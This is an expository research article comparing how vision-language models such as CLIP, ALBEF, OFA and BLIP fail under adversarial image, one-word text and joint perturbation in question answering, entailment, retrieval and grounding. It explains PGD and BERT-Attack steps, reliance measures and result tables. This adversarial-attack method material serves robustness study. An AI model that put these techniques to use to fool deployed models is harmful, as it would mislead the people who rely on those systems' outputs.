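# Which input is the weak one: adversarial vulnerability to image, text and joint perturbation in visual question answering, visual entailment and cross-modal retrieval

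## The three tasks, the models and the ways of perturbing them

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes a picture and a piece of text and produces a result that depends on both. Like other neural networks, it is vulnerable to adversarial perturbation, a very slight change to the input chosen to make the model fail on an example it previously handled correctly. An attacker can alter the pixels (image-only perturbation), the words (text-only perturbation) or both in the same example (joint perturbation).

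The weaker input seems to vary with the task. Published measurements only partly support the common summary that models fail at visual question answering when the text alone changes, but fail at visual entailment and image-text retrieval only when both inputs change. These measurements are hard to interpret without knowing what each task requires of a model and how an attack works.

### The tasks

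In visual question answering, the model gets an image and a question about it and must answer correctly. Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015), in *VQA*, set the task in this open form, with questions such as "How many slices of pizza are there?" In their dataset, 89.32% of the answers are a single word. Most attack studies use the successor dataset, VQAv2. Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2017), in *Making the V in VQA Matter*, built it by finding, for most questions, a second, similar photograph that calls for a different answer. For example, "Is the umbrella upside down?" comes with one picture where the answer is yes and one where it is no. VQAv2 has about 1.1 million image-question pairs on some 200,000 photographs from MSCOCO, a large collection of everyday scenes. The VQA project's download page lists 443,757 questions for training, 214,354 for validation and 447,793 for testing.

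An error in this task has degrees. Ten people answered each question, and a model's answer scores

$$\text{accuracy} = \min\left(\frac{\text{number of people who gave that answer}}{3},\ 1\right)$$

so an answer that two of the ten gave earns two thirds of a mark. The scoring program first evens out trivial differences: according to VQA's *Results Format Overview*, it lower-cases everything, turns number words into digits and drops articles. Attack studies need a plain right or wrong, and they have to draw the line somewhere. Yin, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *VLATTACK*, accept only the answer with the highest score. That is strict. Agrawal and colleagues themselves give "white", "tan" and "off-white" as answers that may all be correct for one question, and under the strict rule a model that slides from "white" to "off-white" has failed.

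Visual entailment is the task of deciding whether an image supports a sentence. *Visual Entailment* (Xie, Lai and colleagues, 2019) defined three labels: entailment if the image gives enough evidence that the sentence is true, contradiction if it gives enough evidence that the sentence is false, and neutral otherwise. In an example from *VEglue* (2024), a sentence mentioning a girl and a boy is entailed by a photograph showing both and contradicted by a photograph showing only a boy. If the sentence becomes "a girl and a boy are waiting for their father", the label for the first photograph is neutral, because the photograph doesn't give enough evidence either way. The model outputs one of the three labels, and any label other than the annotated one is an error.

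The standard dataset for visual entailment is SNLI-VE, which has 529,527 training pairs, 17,858 validation pairs and 17,901 test pairs, spread almost evenly over the labels. Xie and colleagues made it by replacing the written premises of an older text-only dataset with photographs, which left many neutral labels wrong. *e-SNLI-VE* (2020) found that 30.6% of the neutral labels in a sample were wrong, and *Probing Vision-Language Understanding through the Visual Entailment Task* (2025) gives the figure as 39%.

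Cross-modal retrieval means searching for text with an image, or for images with text. In image-to-text retrieval, the query is a photograph and the model ranks a stored set of captions, called the gallery. In text-to-image retrieval, the query is a description such as "a man in a green shirt on a ladder" and the model ranks a gallery of photographs. The usual test sets are 1,000 images from Flickr30K, a collection of 31,783 photographs of everyday activities, and 5,000 images from MSCOCO, both with five captions per image. Because the model outputs a ranking, whether it has made an error depends on the cut-off. Researchers report recall at 1, 5 and 10 (R@1, R@5, R@10), the share of queries for which a correct item appears among the first one, five or ten results. A perturbation that moves the right photograph from first place to fourth therefore lowers R@1 but doesn't change R@5.

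### The models

All the models here begin with encoders, networks that turn an input into vectors of numbers called embeddings. The models differ in where they bring the image and text together. Zhang, Yi and Sang (2022), in *Towards Adversarial Attack on Vision-Language Pre-training Models*, sort them into aligned and fused models.

CLIP is the standard aligned model. It has one encoder for images and one for text, and *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper that introduced it, describes training on 400 million image-text pairs. Training works on batches. As *Generative Models* (2026) explains, a batch of *N* pairs gives an *N* × *N* table of similarities, and training raises the entries for true pairs and lowers the rest. The similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings *u* and *v*:

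$$s(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert}$$

CLIP combines image and text only in the single number *s*. This is enough for retrieval, where the model just has to sort the gallery by *s*. In the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, CLIP can only do retrieval because it has no component that produces an answer or an entailment label.

A fused model adds a component that combines the image and text. *Align before Fuse* (Li, Selvaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced one such model, ALBEF, which appears throughout the attack literature. A twelve-layer image encoder and a six-layer text encoder feed a six-layer multimodal encoder. Each layer of the multimodal encoder uses cross-attention to add information from the image-region vectors to the word vectors. For question answering, a decoder then generates the answer, which Li and colleagues restrict to 3,192 candidates. For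 entailment, a small classifier uses a summary vector from the multimodal encoder to pick one of the three labels. For retrieval, ALBEF first compares the separate image and text embeddings, much as CLIP does, then runs only the best candidates through the multimodal encoder for a finer matching score. An attack can therefore make retrieval fail before the model combines the two inputs, which is not possible for entailment.

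ALBEF uses one design for all three tasks, so an experimenter can change the task and keep most of the model fixed. Comparing CLIP's results on retrieval with another model's results on question answering changes both the task and the model.

Generative models drop the task-specific output parts. OFA and Unitab, which Yin and colleagues attack, produce every kind of result as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). The models that have since taken over build on a large language model. An image encoder, often one trained the way CLIP's was, turns the picture into vectors, a connecting layer converts these to the format of the language model's own word vectors, and the language model processes them together with the user's text and writes a reply. For an attacker, replacing one word now changes a smaller share of the text, which usually holds instructions as well as the question. The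 reply is also free text, which must be mapped to an answer or a label before it can count as an error. Models that work by writing replies are poorly suited to retrieval, because ranking a gallery would take a separate run for each candidate.

### Changing an image and changing a sentence

To a computer, a colour photograph is a long list of numbers, three per pixel, each between 0 and 255. An image attack sets a perturbation budget ε, the furthest that any of these numbers may move. At ε = 2/255 a value of 120 can end up anywhere from 118 to 122, which the eye does not notice. Within that limit the attacker looks for the change that hurts the model most, and the usual method is projected gradient descent (PGD). One step of it is

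$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\!\left(x^{(t)} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\!\left(\nabla_{x} L\big(x^{(t)}\big)\right)\right)$$

Here *x*⁽ᵗ⁾ is the image after *t* steps and *L* is a loss, a number that grows as the model's output gets worse. The gradient ∇*L* gives, for every pixel value, the direction in which a small change would raise the loss. Each step moves every value by a fixed amount α in that direction. The projection Π then returns any value that has left the permitted range to the nearest limit. With a budget of 2/255, for example, a value that began at 120 and has reached 122.5 returns to 122. The older fast gradient sign method takes a single step of size ε. Zhang and colleagues take ten steps with a budget of 2/255. Yin and colleagues take up to forty with a budget of 16/255, eight times as large, so the two sets of image results are not directly comparable.

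When a task has labels, the loss can measure how little probability the model gives to the correct one. Retrieval has no labels, so Zhang and colleagues attack the embedding instead. They alter the picture so that its embedding moves as far as possible from that of the original, which makes the ranking worse.

The search for an image perturbation is continuous because pixel values can change by small amounts, with small effects that the gradient predicts. The search is also high-dimensional. Once fine-tuned for a task, ALBEF takes images of 384 × 384 pixels, which amount to 442,368 values across three colour channels, and one gradient computation gives a direction for all of them.

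Words can't be changed by small amounts the way pixels can. An attacker with access to the model can compute a gradient for the vector that represents "kid", but a small step along it usually produces a vector that matches no word. Text attacks therefore search for whole-word substitutes. BERT-Attack, the method used in both studies, finds the words that most affect the output. It then uses BERT, a language model trained to fill in blanks, to generate replacements that fit the context, and tests them until one works. Yin and colleagues give an example with a question about a small kid, where replacing "kid" with "child" leaves the answer unchanged but replacing "small" with "cute" changes it.

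Both studies limit the text attack to changing one word. Zhang and colleagues consider ten candidates for that word. Yin and colleagues also discard any new sentence whose similarity in meaning to the original, measured by a separate sentence encoder, is below 0.95. Xie and colleagues report that the average text has 7.4 words in SNLI-VE and 6.1 in VQAv2, so ten candidates at every position would give about 60 or 70 variants. Yin and colleagues attribute the weak results of text attacks in their experiments to the shortness of the texts. Short texts could also make the attacks stronger, since one word in six is a large share of a question.

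There is no common unit for comparing a change of two brightness levels with a change of one word. A finding that the image is weaker than the text therefore applies to one pair of budgets, and a larger word budget might reverse it. The two changes also differ in how they affect meaning. A pixel shift of 2/255 leaves the scene as it was, but a substitute word can change the correct answer, since words such as "cute" and "small" do not mean the same thing.

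### What the attacker knows and what counts as success

With white-box access, the attacker sees the target model's parameters and can compute its gradients. Zhang and colleagues use this setting. With transfer access, the attacker computes the perturbation on a substitute model and hopes it also works on the target. With query access, the attacker can only submit inputs and read the outputs.

Yin and colleagues combine the last two. They assume that a company has tuned a public pre-trained model on private data. The attacker computes the image perturbation on the public version and queries the company's model to see whether it worked. This is an easy case of transfer, because the substitute and target share most or all of their structure. Losing gradient access also hinders image attacks more than text attacks. A word search tries candidates and reads outputs, so it loses little without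 gradients, while PGD follows gradients and has to get them elsewhere. If the image still proves weaker under these conditions, that is stronger evidence than the same finding with white-box access.

The attack success rate is the usual measure of damage:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{examples correct before the perturbation and wrong after it}}{\text{examples correct before the perturbation}}$$

Yin and colleagues follow this definition, with 5,000 correctly handled examples per dataset. The success rate still depends on what counts as "wrong". Their full attack reaches 78.05% on VQAv2 against ViLT, another fused model. But when three human judges rated each of 650 resulting answers, the majority verdict was "definitely wrong" for 287 (44%) and "definitely correct" for 307. Careless judging may account for part of the gap between 78.05% and 44%, but the strict rule about the single best answer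 probably explains much of it.

Zhang and colleagues give no formula, and for entailment they test only pairs whose true label is entailment. Their retrieval figures are most likely the fall in recall, in percentage points, rather than the ratio above. Every image-to-text value for Flickr30K is a multiple of 0.1, which is what a count over all 1,000 test images produces, and several MSCOCO values are lower than the share of queries that ALBEF gets wrong with no attack. The best version of ALBEF has an R@1 of 60.7% for text-to-image search on MSCOCO and 95.9% for image-to-text search on Flickr30K, so on that reading an attack that ruined every correct ranking would score only about 61 on the first and 96 on the second. Image-only and text-only results can still be compared within a column, but retrieval figures cannot be compared with entailment figures.

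Early attacks perturbed one input at a time. In 2018 Xu and colleagues fooled question-answering models by adding noise to the picture, and in 2019 Shah and colleagues changed the wording of the question. Zhang and colleagues point out that such studies used older networks and mostly a single task, which left open whether the picture or the text was more vulnerable in the same model.

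## How to measure dependence on one input

A model can depend on an input in two senses. Modality reliance is how much its correct answers depend on the information in that input. Modality sensitivity is how easily a small change to that input makes it fail. Low reliance doesn't imply low sensitivity, because a model that hardly uses the picture may still fail when the picture is changed slightly.

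CSS, a visual question-answering model, nearly ignores the picture on some questions. Gat, Schwartz and Schwing tested it in *Perceptual Score* (2021) on VQA-CP, a rearrangement of VQAv2 in which the usual answers to each type of question differ between the training and test data. CSS answered 83.1% of yes/no questions correctly with the correct picture and 82.5% with a random picture from the test data.

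A model like this could still be easy to mislead through the picture, as a toy example shows. Suppose the model answers "yes" whenever a score is above zero. The question contributes +2. Each of the 442,368 pixel values, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, has a weight of +0.001 or −0.001, with the signs assigned at random. Swapping one photograph for another might change a typical value by 0.3, but the positive and negative effects mostly cancel, and the score moves by only about 0.2. The answer stays "yes", so the model barely relies on the image. An attacker who can change each value by up to 2/255 can push every value in the direction that lowers the score. The effects then all add up, and the score falls by 442,368 × 0.001 × 2/255, or about 3.5. The answer flips, although the photograph looks the same as before. Real networks are not linear, but they also have very many pixel inputs, and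 an attacker can use the gradient to make small effects add up that would mostly cancel between ordinary photographs.

Conversely, a model may need the picture for every answer and still withstand small changes to it. In *Search-Based Testing of Modality Sensitivity in Vision Language Models*, Weissl, Breitembach and Stocco (2026) therefore treat their comparisons of image-only, text-only and joint perturbation as descriptions of behaviour under the changes they tried, not as evidence of which input a model relies on internally.

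### Removing or shuffling an input

The simplest test of reliance is to take an input away and see how much accuracy falls. For the image,

$$V = \text{Acc}(\text{image, text}) - \text{Acc}(\text{no image, text})$$

Parcalabescu and Frank (2022) report in *MM-SHAP* that LXMERT, a fused model, answers 31% of questions correctly without the image and 8% without the question. They argue that the gap reflects the task more than the model, because "How many" implies that the answer is a number, whereas the image alone doesn't indicate what is being asked.

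The perceptual score of Gat and colleagues replaces the input instead of deleting it. They keep the question, borrow the image from a randomly chosen example *j*, and average over several draws:

$$P_{\text{image}} = \text{Acc}(v_i, t_i) - \text{average over } j \text{ of } \text{Acc}(v_j, t_i)$$

Here *v* is an image and *t* is a text. The text score is calculated the same way, using borrowed questions. LXMERT's accuracy on VQAv2 drops from 69.0% to 36.5% with shuffled images and to 27.4% with shuffled questions, which gives scores of 32.5 for the image and 41.6 for the question. By this measure, LXMERT relies somewhat more on the question.

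These raw scores are hard to compare across tasks, because a model has less accuracy to lose on a task whose answers are easy to guess. Gat and colleagues therefore correct them in two ways. One divides the score by the gap between perfect accuracy and the accuracy of always giving the most common answer. The other divides the score by the model's own accuracy, so that a strong model doesn't appear to use an input more just because it has more accuracy to lose. For LXMERT on VQAv2, both corrections give about 47% for the image and 60% for the question.

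Deletion and shuffling both miss any use of an input that doesn't show up as a change in accuracy. If a model misinterprets the image and answers wrongly, its accuracy on that example is zero before the image is removed and usually zero afterward, so the score shows no use of the image. Parcalabescu and Frank point out a different problem with matching tasks. A model that correctly rejects a photograph of a dog for a caption about a cat will normally reject a random replacement photograph as well, so the image again scores zero even though the model had to use it both times. Retrieval relies on this kind of matching. In visual entailment, too, "neutral" or "contradiction" may remain the right label when a random photograph replaces the original.

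*SHAPE* (2022) points out that the perceptual score also averages together opposite effects, which can cancel. A random replacement from an example with the same label tends to support the right answer, while one from an example with a different label works against it. *SHAPE* proposes measuring the two effects separately.

### Dividing the credit: MM-SHAP

Parcalabescu and Frank's measure, MM-SHAP, divides credit for the model's output score among the words (or parts of words) and image patches (usually 16) in the input. It does not use accuracy, so it works the same way whether the model's answer is right or wrong. The method is based on the Shapley value from game theory, which splits a payout fairly among players who cooperated.

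The calculation starts with every piece hidden: a mask marker stands in for each word and black for each patch. Revealing the pieces one at a time, in random order, changes the output *f* step by step. The Shapley value of piece *j* is the average change it causes when it appears, where *S* is the set of pieces already visible:

$$\phi_j = \text{average over orders of } \big[f(S \cup \{j\}) - f(S)\big]$$

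The text share is then the part of the total that belongs to words:

$$\text{T-SHAP} = \frac{\sum_{\text{text}} |\phi_j|}{\sum_{\text{text}} |\phi_j| + \sum_{\text{image}} |\phi_j|}$$

The image share is the remainder. An exact calculation would need every possible combination of visible pieces, so Parcalabescu and Frank sample the combinations. With 40 pieces, they run the model 81 times per example.

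Models differ in how much they rely on text, even on the same task. On VQAv2, the text share is 51.5% for LXMERT and 66.7% for the version of ALBEF tuned for question answering. On matching photographs with their captions, it is 50.3% for CLIP and 63.4% for the version of ALBEF tuned for retrieval. Reliance can also change within a model. LXMERT's text share is 35.5% when the caption fits the photograph and 62.8% when it does not.

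Gat and colleagues found that LXMERT leans towards text. Parcalabescu and Frank's results disagree with this finding less than they suggest. The perceptual scores of 41.6 for text and 32.5 for images give text a 56% share, compared with 51.5% by MM-SHAP. The 41.9% text share that Parcalabescu and Frank cite as evidence of a visual preference comes from caption matching, not question answering.

MM-SHAP is a proportion, so a model that responds strongly to both inputs and a model that responds weakly to both can each score 50%. It uses absolute values, so a word that pushes the model towards a mistake counts as much as one that helps. The result may also depend on how finely the experimenter divides the image, because positive and negative effects inside one large patch cancel, while those of several small patches add up. Parcalabescu and Frank limit this problem by keeping the number of patches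 close to the number of words. They tested only encoder models, so their figures don't apply to models that write replies.

### Removing the interaction: EMAP

Some answers can't be attributed to either input alone. For example, a model might be asked "Is the umbrella upside down?" and "Is the umbrella the right way up?" about each of two photographs, one of an inverted umbrella and one of an upright one. Its scores for "yes" might be as follows.

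| | Inverted umbrella | Upright umbrella |
|---|---|---|
| Upside down? | +2 | −2 |
| Right way up? | −2 | +2 |

A model can be right every time even when neither the question nor the photograph alone makes any answer more likely. In that case, it makes little sense to ask which input the model relies on more. A Shapley calculation hides this interaction because it splits the credit for it between the two inputs.

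Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, built a test for this case, empirical multimodally-additive function projection (EMAP). It converts a model's outputs into the closest approximation that merely adds a contribution from the text to a contribution from the image. The experimenter runs the model on every text with every image in a set of *N* examples, then computes

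$$\hat f(t_i, v_i) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_j f(t_i, v_j) + \frac{1}{N}\sum_j f(t_j, v_i) - \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{j,k} f(t_j, v_k)$$

These terms are the average score of this text over all images, the average score of this image over all texts, and the overall average, which is subtracted because the first two terms both include it. In the umbrella table every row and column averages zero, so the projected model does no better than chance. The drop in accuracy from *f* to its projection shows how much the model gains from combining the inputs.

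On samples of 500 examples from VQAv2, the projection lowers LXMERT's accuracy from 70.3% to 40.5%, while always giving the most common answer scores 23.4%. Many of LXMERT's correct answers therefore depend on combining the question and the picture. But this doesn't hold for image-text models in general. Hessel and Lee also tried seven tasks built from social media posts, such as judging the sentiment of a tweet with a picture, and on six of them the projection caused essentially no drop in their best models' performance.

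EMAP measures the interaction but does not divide the remaining 40.5% between image and text. Each result is also specific to one model and one dataset, and Hessel and Lee warn against reading it as a fact about the reasoning a task requires. The computation grows with the square of *N*, so 500 examples require scoring 250,000 combinations of text and image. EMAP averages scores over a fixed list of answers, so it doesn't apply directly to free-text replies.

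### Why two budgets cannot be equated

Measuring sensitivity means making small changes, but pixel and word budgets share no unit. A word budget doesn't even limit how far a new word may lie from the old one, only how many words may change. Weissl and colleagues put both kinds of change on a scale from 0 to 1 and still caution that the two budgets are "not metrically equivalent". (They also combine damage and size of change in a single score, whose equal weighting of the inputs is a choice.)

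The choice of budgets can decide which input looks weaker. If an attacker always finds the best change, success never falls as the budget grows, because a larger budget permits every change a smaller one does. Image-only success is zero at an image budget of zero, while at 255/255 the attacker can substitute any picture. If text-only success lies between the image-only success rates at these two budgets, the text looks weaker at low image budgets and the image looks weaker at high ones.

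Yin and colleagues attacked BLIP, another fused model, on VQAv2. Their image attack succeeds on 25.0% of examples at 16/255, and replacing one word succeeds on 21.0%, which makes the image appear slightly weaker. But image-only success must fall to zero as the perturbation budget does, so somewhere below 16/255 the order reverses and the text becomes the weaker input.

Even with fixed budgets, the ranking depends on how well the attacker uses them. The 25.0% comes from Yin and colleagues' image attack, which disturbs the model's internal features at every stage. With the same pixel budget, the best of the three older image attacks they tried reaches 11.8% on BLIP, well below the 21.0% for changing one word. Zhang and colleagues found a similar reversal when they changed only the attack's target inside ALBEF. For image-to-text search on MSCOCO, the damage to R@1 was 24.5 from the text and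 48.6 from the image when they targeted the summary vectors of the separate encoders, but 26.8 from the text and 23.5 from the image when they targeted that of the multimodal encoder.

An attack success rate is a lower bound on sensitivity at one budget. A ranking of the inputs is more trustworthy if it holds over a range of budgets and with the strongest available attack on each input.

### When the new word changes the right answer

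Substituting a word can change the correct answer, so a changed output is not always an error. If "What colour is the small dog?" becomes "What colour is the cute dog?" and the photograph shows two dogs, a different answer may be correct. Yin and colleagues still score against the original answer, so a model that gives the new correct answer counts as fooled. In retrieval, replacing "green" with "blue" in "a man in a green shirt" may likewise make another photograph the best match.

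Similarity thresholds are the usual safeguard against rewordings that change the meaning. Yin and colleagues require a similarity of 0.95 from their sentence encoder, but replacing "small" with "cute" still passed. Short texts probably contribute to the problem, because when five of six words stay the same, the encoder's vectors for the two sentences are likely to stay close even if the sixth word changes the meaning. A higher threshold would remove more of these cases, but also rewordings that preserve the meaning and fool the model. Weissl and colleagues let their search stop at a similarity of 0.7, with a different encoder and much longer prompts, and acknowledge that such similarity does not guarantee the same meaning.

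Human checks can do better if the judges see the altered image and question. The judges Yin and colleagues hired saw the model's new answer beside the original image and question, so they could tell whether the answer was wrong for the old question, but not whether it was right for the new one. Their judgments still reveal a scoring problem that affects image attacks too. For an older attack that changes only the image, the nominal success rate was 50.4%, but the judges found the answer definitely wrong in only 179 of 650 cases (28%).

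Weissl and colleagues gave participants the altered image and the exact altered prompt, and asked them to draw boxes around named objects or reject the example as too unclear. Participants accepted 60% to 76% of examples, depending on the model under attack. In 9% to 22% of assessments, they rejected the example because the prompt was unclear. On accepted examples, people's boxes overlapped the correct ones by 0.47 to 0.54 on average, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.01 to 0.24 for the models. Many of the models' failures were therefore real. But agreement between participants on which examples were usable was only 0.2, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement, which is too low to determine whether an individual example is valid.

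For question answering, the equivalent check would be to have people answer the altered question, and to count an attack as successful only if they still gave the original answer and the model did not. This would mostly lower the success rates of text-only attacks, because small pixel changes rarely affect the right answer. The check is therefore more important for a claim that text is the weaker input than for a claim that the image is.

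### A yardstick for joint results

Joint perturbation usually succeeds more often than either single change, but that is no sign that the two changes reinforce each other. Two attempts at breaking an example simply give two chances. Let *p* be the success rate of image-only perturbation and *q* that of text-only perturbation on the same examples. If the two succeed independently, an example survives both with probability (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*), so the share that fails under at least one is

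$$1 - (1 - p)(1 - q)$$

When *p* and *q* are both 50%, this gives 75%. The joint gain, which is the joint rate minus the stronger single rate, would be 25 percentage points even if the changes did not interact.

Independence is an assumption, but firm limits hold without it. The share of examples that fail under either single change must satisfy

$$\max(p, q) \;\le\; \text{share} \;\le\; \min(p + q,\ 1)$$

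It is at its lower limit if the stronger attack also breaks every example that the weaker one breaks, and at its upper limit if the two attacks break as few of the same examples as possible.

The figures that Yin and colleagues report for VQAv2 show how to use this:

| Model | Image-only | Text-only | Expected under independence | Limits for either change | Reported joint rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
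| ViLT | 65.2% | 17.2% | 71.2% | 65.2–82.4% | 78.1% |
| OFA | 54.1% | 10.2% | 58.7% | 54.1–64.3% | 78.8% |

ViLT's joint rate exceeds the independence figure but stays within the limits, so the single attacks could account for all of it if they rarely break the same examples. OFA's joint rate exceeds the upper limit by more than 14 points, which means that of the 5,000 examples, the joint attack broke more than 700 that neither single attack broke.

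Even OFA's result doesn't show why the joint attack causes extra failures. The attack, by Yin and colleagues, tries changing the image alone, then the text alone, then both together, adjusting the image to each candidate sentence. The extra failures may come from an interaction between the inputs or from the additional attempts. To separate the two, an experimenter would have to give the single-input attacks the same number of attempts.

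When the joint rate is below the upper limit, comparing it with the rate expected under independence is even weaker, because examples differ in how fragile they are. Suppose each attack breaks 80% of a fragile half of the data and 20% of a sturdy half, independently within each half. Each attack then breaks 50% of the data overall, and the independence formula predicts that 75% will fail under at least one change, but the actual share is 66%. A joint rate of 70% would look like interference even though it is higher than the single changes explain.

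A joint rate can also fall below the lower limit. That limit applies to an attacker who may try each change separately. When an attacker applies both at once, the changes may work against each other. In an entailment example from Zhang and colleagues, changing the image alone makes ALBEF give the wrong label, but adding an independently chosen word change restores the right one.

The formula also requires true success rates on the same examples, so drops in recall, such as the retrieval figures of Zhang and colleagues, cannot be used. Researchers who record the outcome for every example can instead count how many fail under the image change, the text change or only the combination, without assuming independence.

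## What side-by-side comparisons across tasks found

Three studies changed the image and the text separately, in the same models, on more than one task. Two of them, one by Zhang and colleagues and one by Yin and colleagues, used adversarial changes and also tried changing both inputs together. *Benchmarking Robustness of Multimodal Image-Text Models under Distribution Shift* (Qiu, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) used ordinary damage, such as blur and typing errors, that was not designed to mislead a particular model.

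None of these studies tested question answering, entailment and retrieval together. Zhang and colleagues tested retrieval, entailment and visual grounding, in which a model finds the part of an image that a phrase describes. Yin and colleagues tested question answering, entailment, grounding and visual reasoning on the NLVR2 dataset, in which a model judges whether a sentence is true of a pair of photographs. Qiu and colleagues tested retrieval, entailment and visual reasoning, as well as captioning and image generation, which each have only one input to perturb. Any ranking of the three main tasks therefore has to combine results from different models and attacks. The cleanest comparisons, retrieval against entailment in ALBEF and question answering against entailment in OFA, keep the model fixed.

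Zhang and colleagues also varied which outputs inside the model the attack disturbs. In a fused model, the attack can target the output of the separate encoders or of the multimodal encoder, and in each case it can disturb the summary vector alone or all the vectors. They tried image-only, text-only and joint perturbation on each of these four targets. For joint perturbation, they computed an image change and a word change independently, then combined them.

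The table gives the main results in percent. The white-box rows come from Zhang and colleagues, the transfer rows from Yin and colleagues, and the rows for ordinary damage from Qiu and colleagues.

| Task and dataset | Model | Access and budget | Image-only | Text-only | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image-to-text retrieval, Flickr30K | ALBEF | White-box, 2/255, one word | 48.7 | 10.1 | 64.8 |
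| Image-to-text retrieval, Flickr30K | CLIP | White-box, 2/255, one word | 56.2 | 19.6 | 64.0 |
| Retrieval in both directions, Flickr30K | ALBEF | Ordinary damage | 8.7 | 4.5 | not tested |
| Retrieval in both directions, Flickr30K | CLIP, not fine-tuned | Ordinary damage | 6.5 | 7.8 | not tested |
| Entailment, SNLI-VE | ALBEF | White-box, 2/255, one word | 42.3 | 33.2 | 52.7 |
| Entailment, SNLI-VE | TCL | White-box, 2/255, one word | 32.9 | 37.2 | 49.9 |
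| Entailment, SNLI-VE | OFA | Transfer and query, 16/255, one word | 29.2 | 10.5 | 41.8 |
| Question answering, VQAv2 | ViLT | Transfer and query, 16/255, one word | 65.2 | 17.2 | 78.1 |
| Question answering, VQAv2 | OFA | Transfer and query, 16/255, one word | 54.1 | 10.2 | 78.8 |
| Question answering, VQAv2 | Unitab | Transfer and query, 16/255, one word | 48.4 | 14.2 | 62.2 |
| Question answering, VQAv2 | BLIP | Transfer and query, 16/255, one word | 25.0 | 21.0 | 48.8 |
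| Visual reasoning, NLVR2 | ViLT | Transfer and query, 16/255, one word | 52.2 | 32.2 | 66.7 |
| Visual reasoning, NLVR2 | BLIP | Transfer and query, 16/255, one word | 27.2 | 33.1 | 52.7 |
| Grounding, RefCOCO+ | ALBEF | White-box, 2/255, one word | 16.0 | 9.8 | 19.2 |
| Grounding, RefCOCO | Unitab | Transfer and query, 4/255, one word | 89.7 | 13.7 | 93.5 |

The white-box retrieval rows show the drop in R@1, in percentage points, when the attack targets the summary vectors of the separate encoders. The white-box rows for entailment and grounding show attack success rates when the attack targets all the vectors of the multimodal encoder. The values for ordinary damage are average relative drops in total recall.

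### The image is usually the weaker input

At these budgets, changing the image usually does more damage than changing one word, including in visual question answering. In the ALBEF retrieval results, image-only attacks lower R@1 more than text-only attacks do in 14 of the 16 combinations of dataset, search direction and attack target. Both exceptions are on MSCOCO, with the multimodal encoder's summary vector as the target. For CLIP, image-only attacks lower R@1 more in every combination. Yin and colleagues found that image-only attacks succeeded more often than text-only attacks in 12 of 13 pairings of model and dataset, including VQAv2 on all four models they tried.

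In retrieval, changing the image also does more damage relative to changing the text when more results are counted. In ALBEF's image-to-text results on Flickr30K, changing one word lowers R@1 by 10.1 points but R@10 by only 1.1, while changing the image lowers R@1 by 48.7 points and R@10 by 29.4. An application that shows ten results would therefore lose few correct captions to the word change but many to the image change.

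These rankings do not depend heavily on the choice of image attack. Yin and colleagues compared their image attack with three older ones at the same pixel budget. The best older attack still beats changing one word in 11 of the 13 pairings, and both exceptions involve BLIP. However, the budgets favour the image attacks, which can change each pixel value by up to 16/255, while the text attack can change only one word.

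Models differ mainly in how vulnerable they are to image attacks. On VQAv2, text-only success ranges from 10.2% to 21.0% across the four models, while image-only success ranges from 25.0% to 65.2%. On NLVR2, one-word text attacks succeed about equally often against ViLT (32.2%) and BLIP (33.1%), but image attacks succeed on 52.2% of examples for ViLT and only 27.2% for BLIP. Text is therefore BLIP's weaker input on NLVR2 mainly because BLIP resists image attacks better than ViLT does. Zhang and colleagues' experiments on CLIP show the same pattern. Replacing its transformer image encoder with an older convolutional one raises the image-only damage on Flickr30K from 56.2 to 63.3 points, while the text-only damage stays about the same (19.6 and 18.5).

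Text-only attacks do not consistently succeed more often on longer texts, which weakens Yin and colleagues' suggestion that the low success rates are mainly due to short texts. Against OFA, changing one word succeeds on 13.2% of RefCOCO examples, where texts average only 3.57 words, compared with 10.2% of VQAv2 examples and 10.5% of SNLI-VE examples, whose texts are the longest of the three. The higher rates on NLVR2 do fit the explanation, because its sentences are usually longer than VQAv2 questions. But each NLVR2 sentence is either true or false of its photographs, so changing one word can also reverse the correct answer.

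Text attacks come much closer to matching image attacks when they can replace more words. *Probing the Robustness of Vision-Language Pretrained Models* (Guan, Ding and colleagues, 2024) tested white-box attacks on 5,000 VQAv2 questions, allowing one, two or three words to be replaced. The paper's prose and tables disagree on some figures, so the figures below are from its main results table.

| Model | Image-only, 8/255 | One word | Two words | Three words |
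|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViLT | 58.0% | 18.7% | 34.1% | 51.0% |
| VisualBERT | 53.4% | 28.4% | 32.7% | 37.7% |
| LXMERT | 55.5% | 33.9% | 48.7% | 59.5% |

The one-word result for ViLT is close to the 17.2% that Yin and colleagues found with a different way of choosing the word. With three words changed, text attacks succeed more often than image attacks on LXMERT and almost as often on ViLT, but three words are about half of a typical question. Five students rated how well 1,000 altered questions kept the original meaning, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the average was between 0.42 and 0.60 depending on the model. Guan and colleagues call the altered questions largely indistinguishable from the originals, which is hard to reconcile with those scores. In some of the extra successes, the change probably altered the question's meaning and the model answered the new question correctly.

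### Reversals within a single task

The weaker input can differ between models on the same task, most clearly in visual entailment. When the attack targets all the vectors of the multimodal encoder, the image is the weaker input in ALBEF (42.3% against 33.2% for text) and the text is the weaker input in TCL (37.2% against 32.9% for the image). The same split appears on three of the four targets. On the fourth, the summary vectors of the separate encoders, each model's image and text rates are within about a point of each other.

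TCL has the same kinds of encoder as ALBEF. According to Qiu and colleagues, the main difference is that TCL's training also compares images with images and texts with texts, while ALBEF's compares only images with texts. The extra training may have made TCL's image side more robust, since its image-only rates are lower than ALBEF's on three of the four targets. Its text-only rates are higher on all four. A change in training is therefore enough to reverse which input is weaker, even when the task and general design stay the same.

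In visual grounding, the weaker input can change with the target of the attack, even within one model. On the RefCOCO+ validation set, ALBEF's text is weaker when the attack targets the separate encoders' summary vectors (10.5% for text, 5.3% for image), but its image is weaker when the attack targets all the vectors of the multimodal encoder (16.0% for image, 9.8% for text).

Grounding results also differ between models. The image attack reaches 89.7% on Unitab but 16.0% on ALBEF. Unitab faced a different attack with twice the pixel budget, but the way each model gives its answer probably matters too. ALBEF ranks regions that a separate detector has already proposed, so the attack succeeds only if another proposal moves to the top. Unitab writes out box coordinates, and its answer counts as wrong if the box's overlap with the correct box is half or less.

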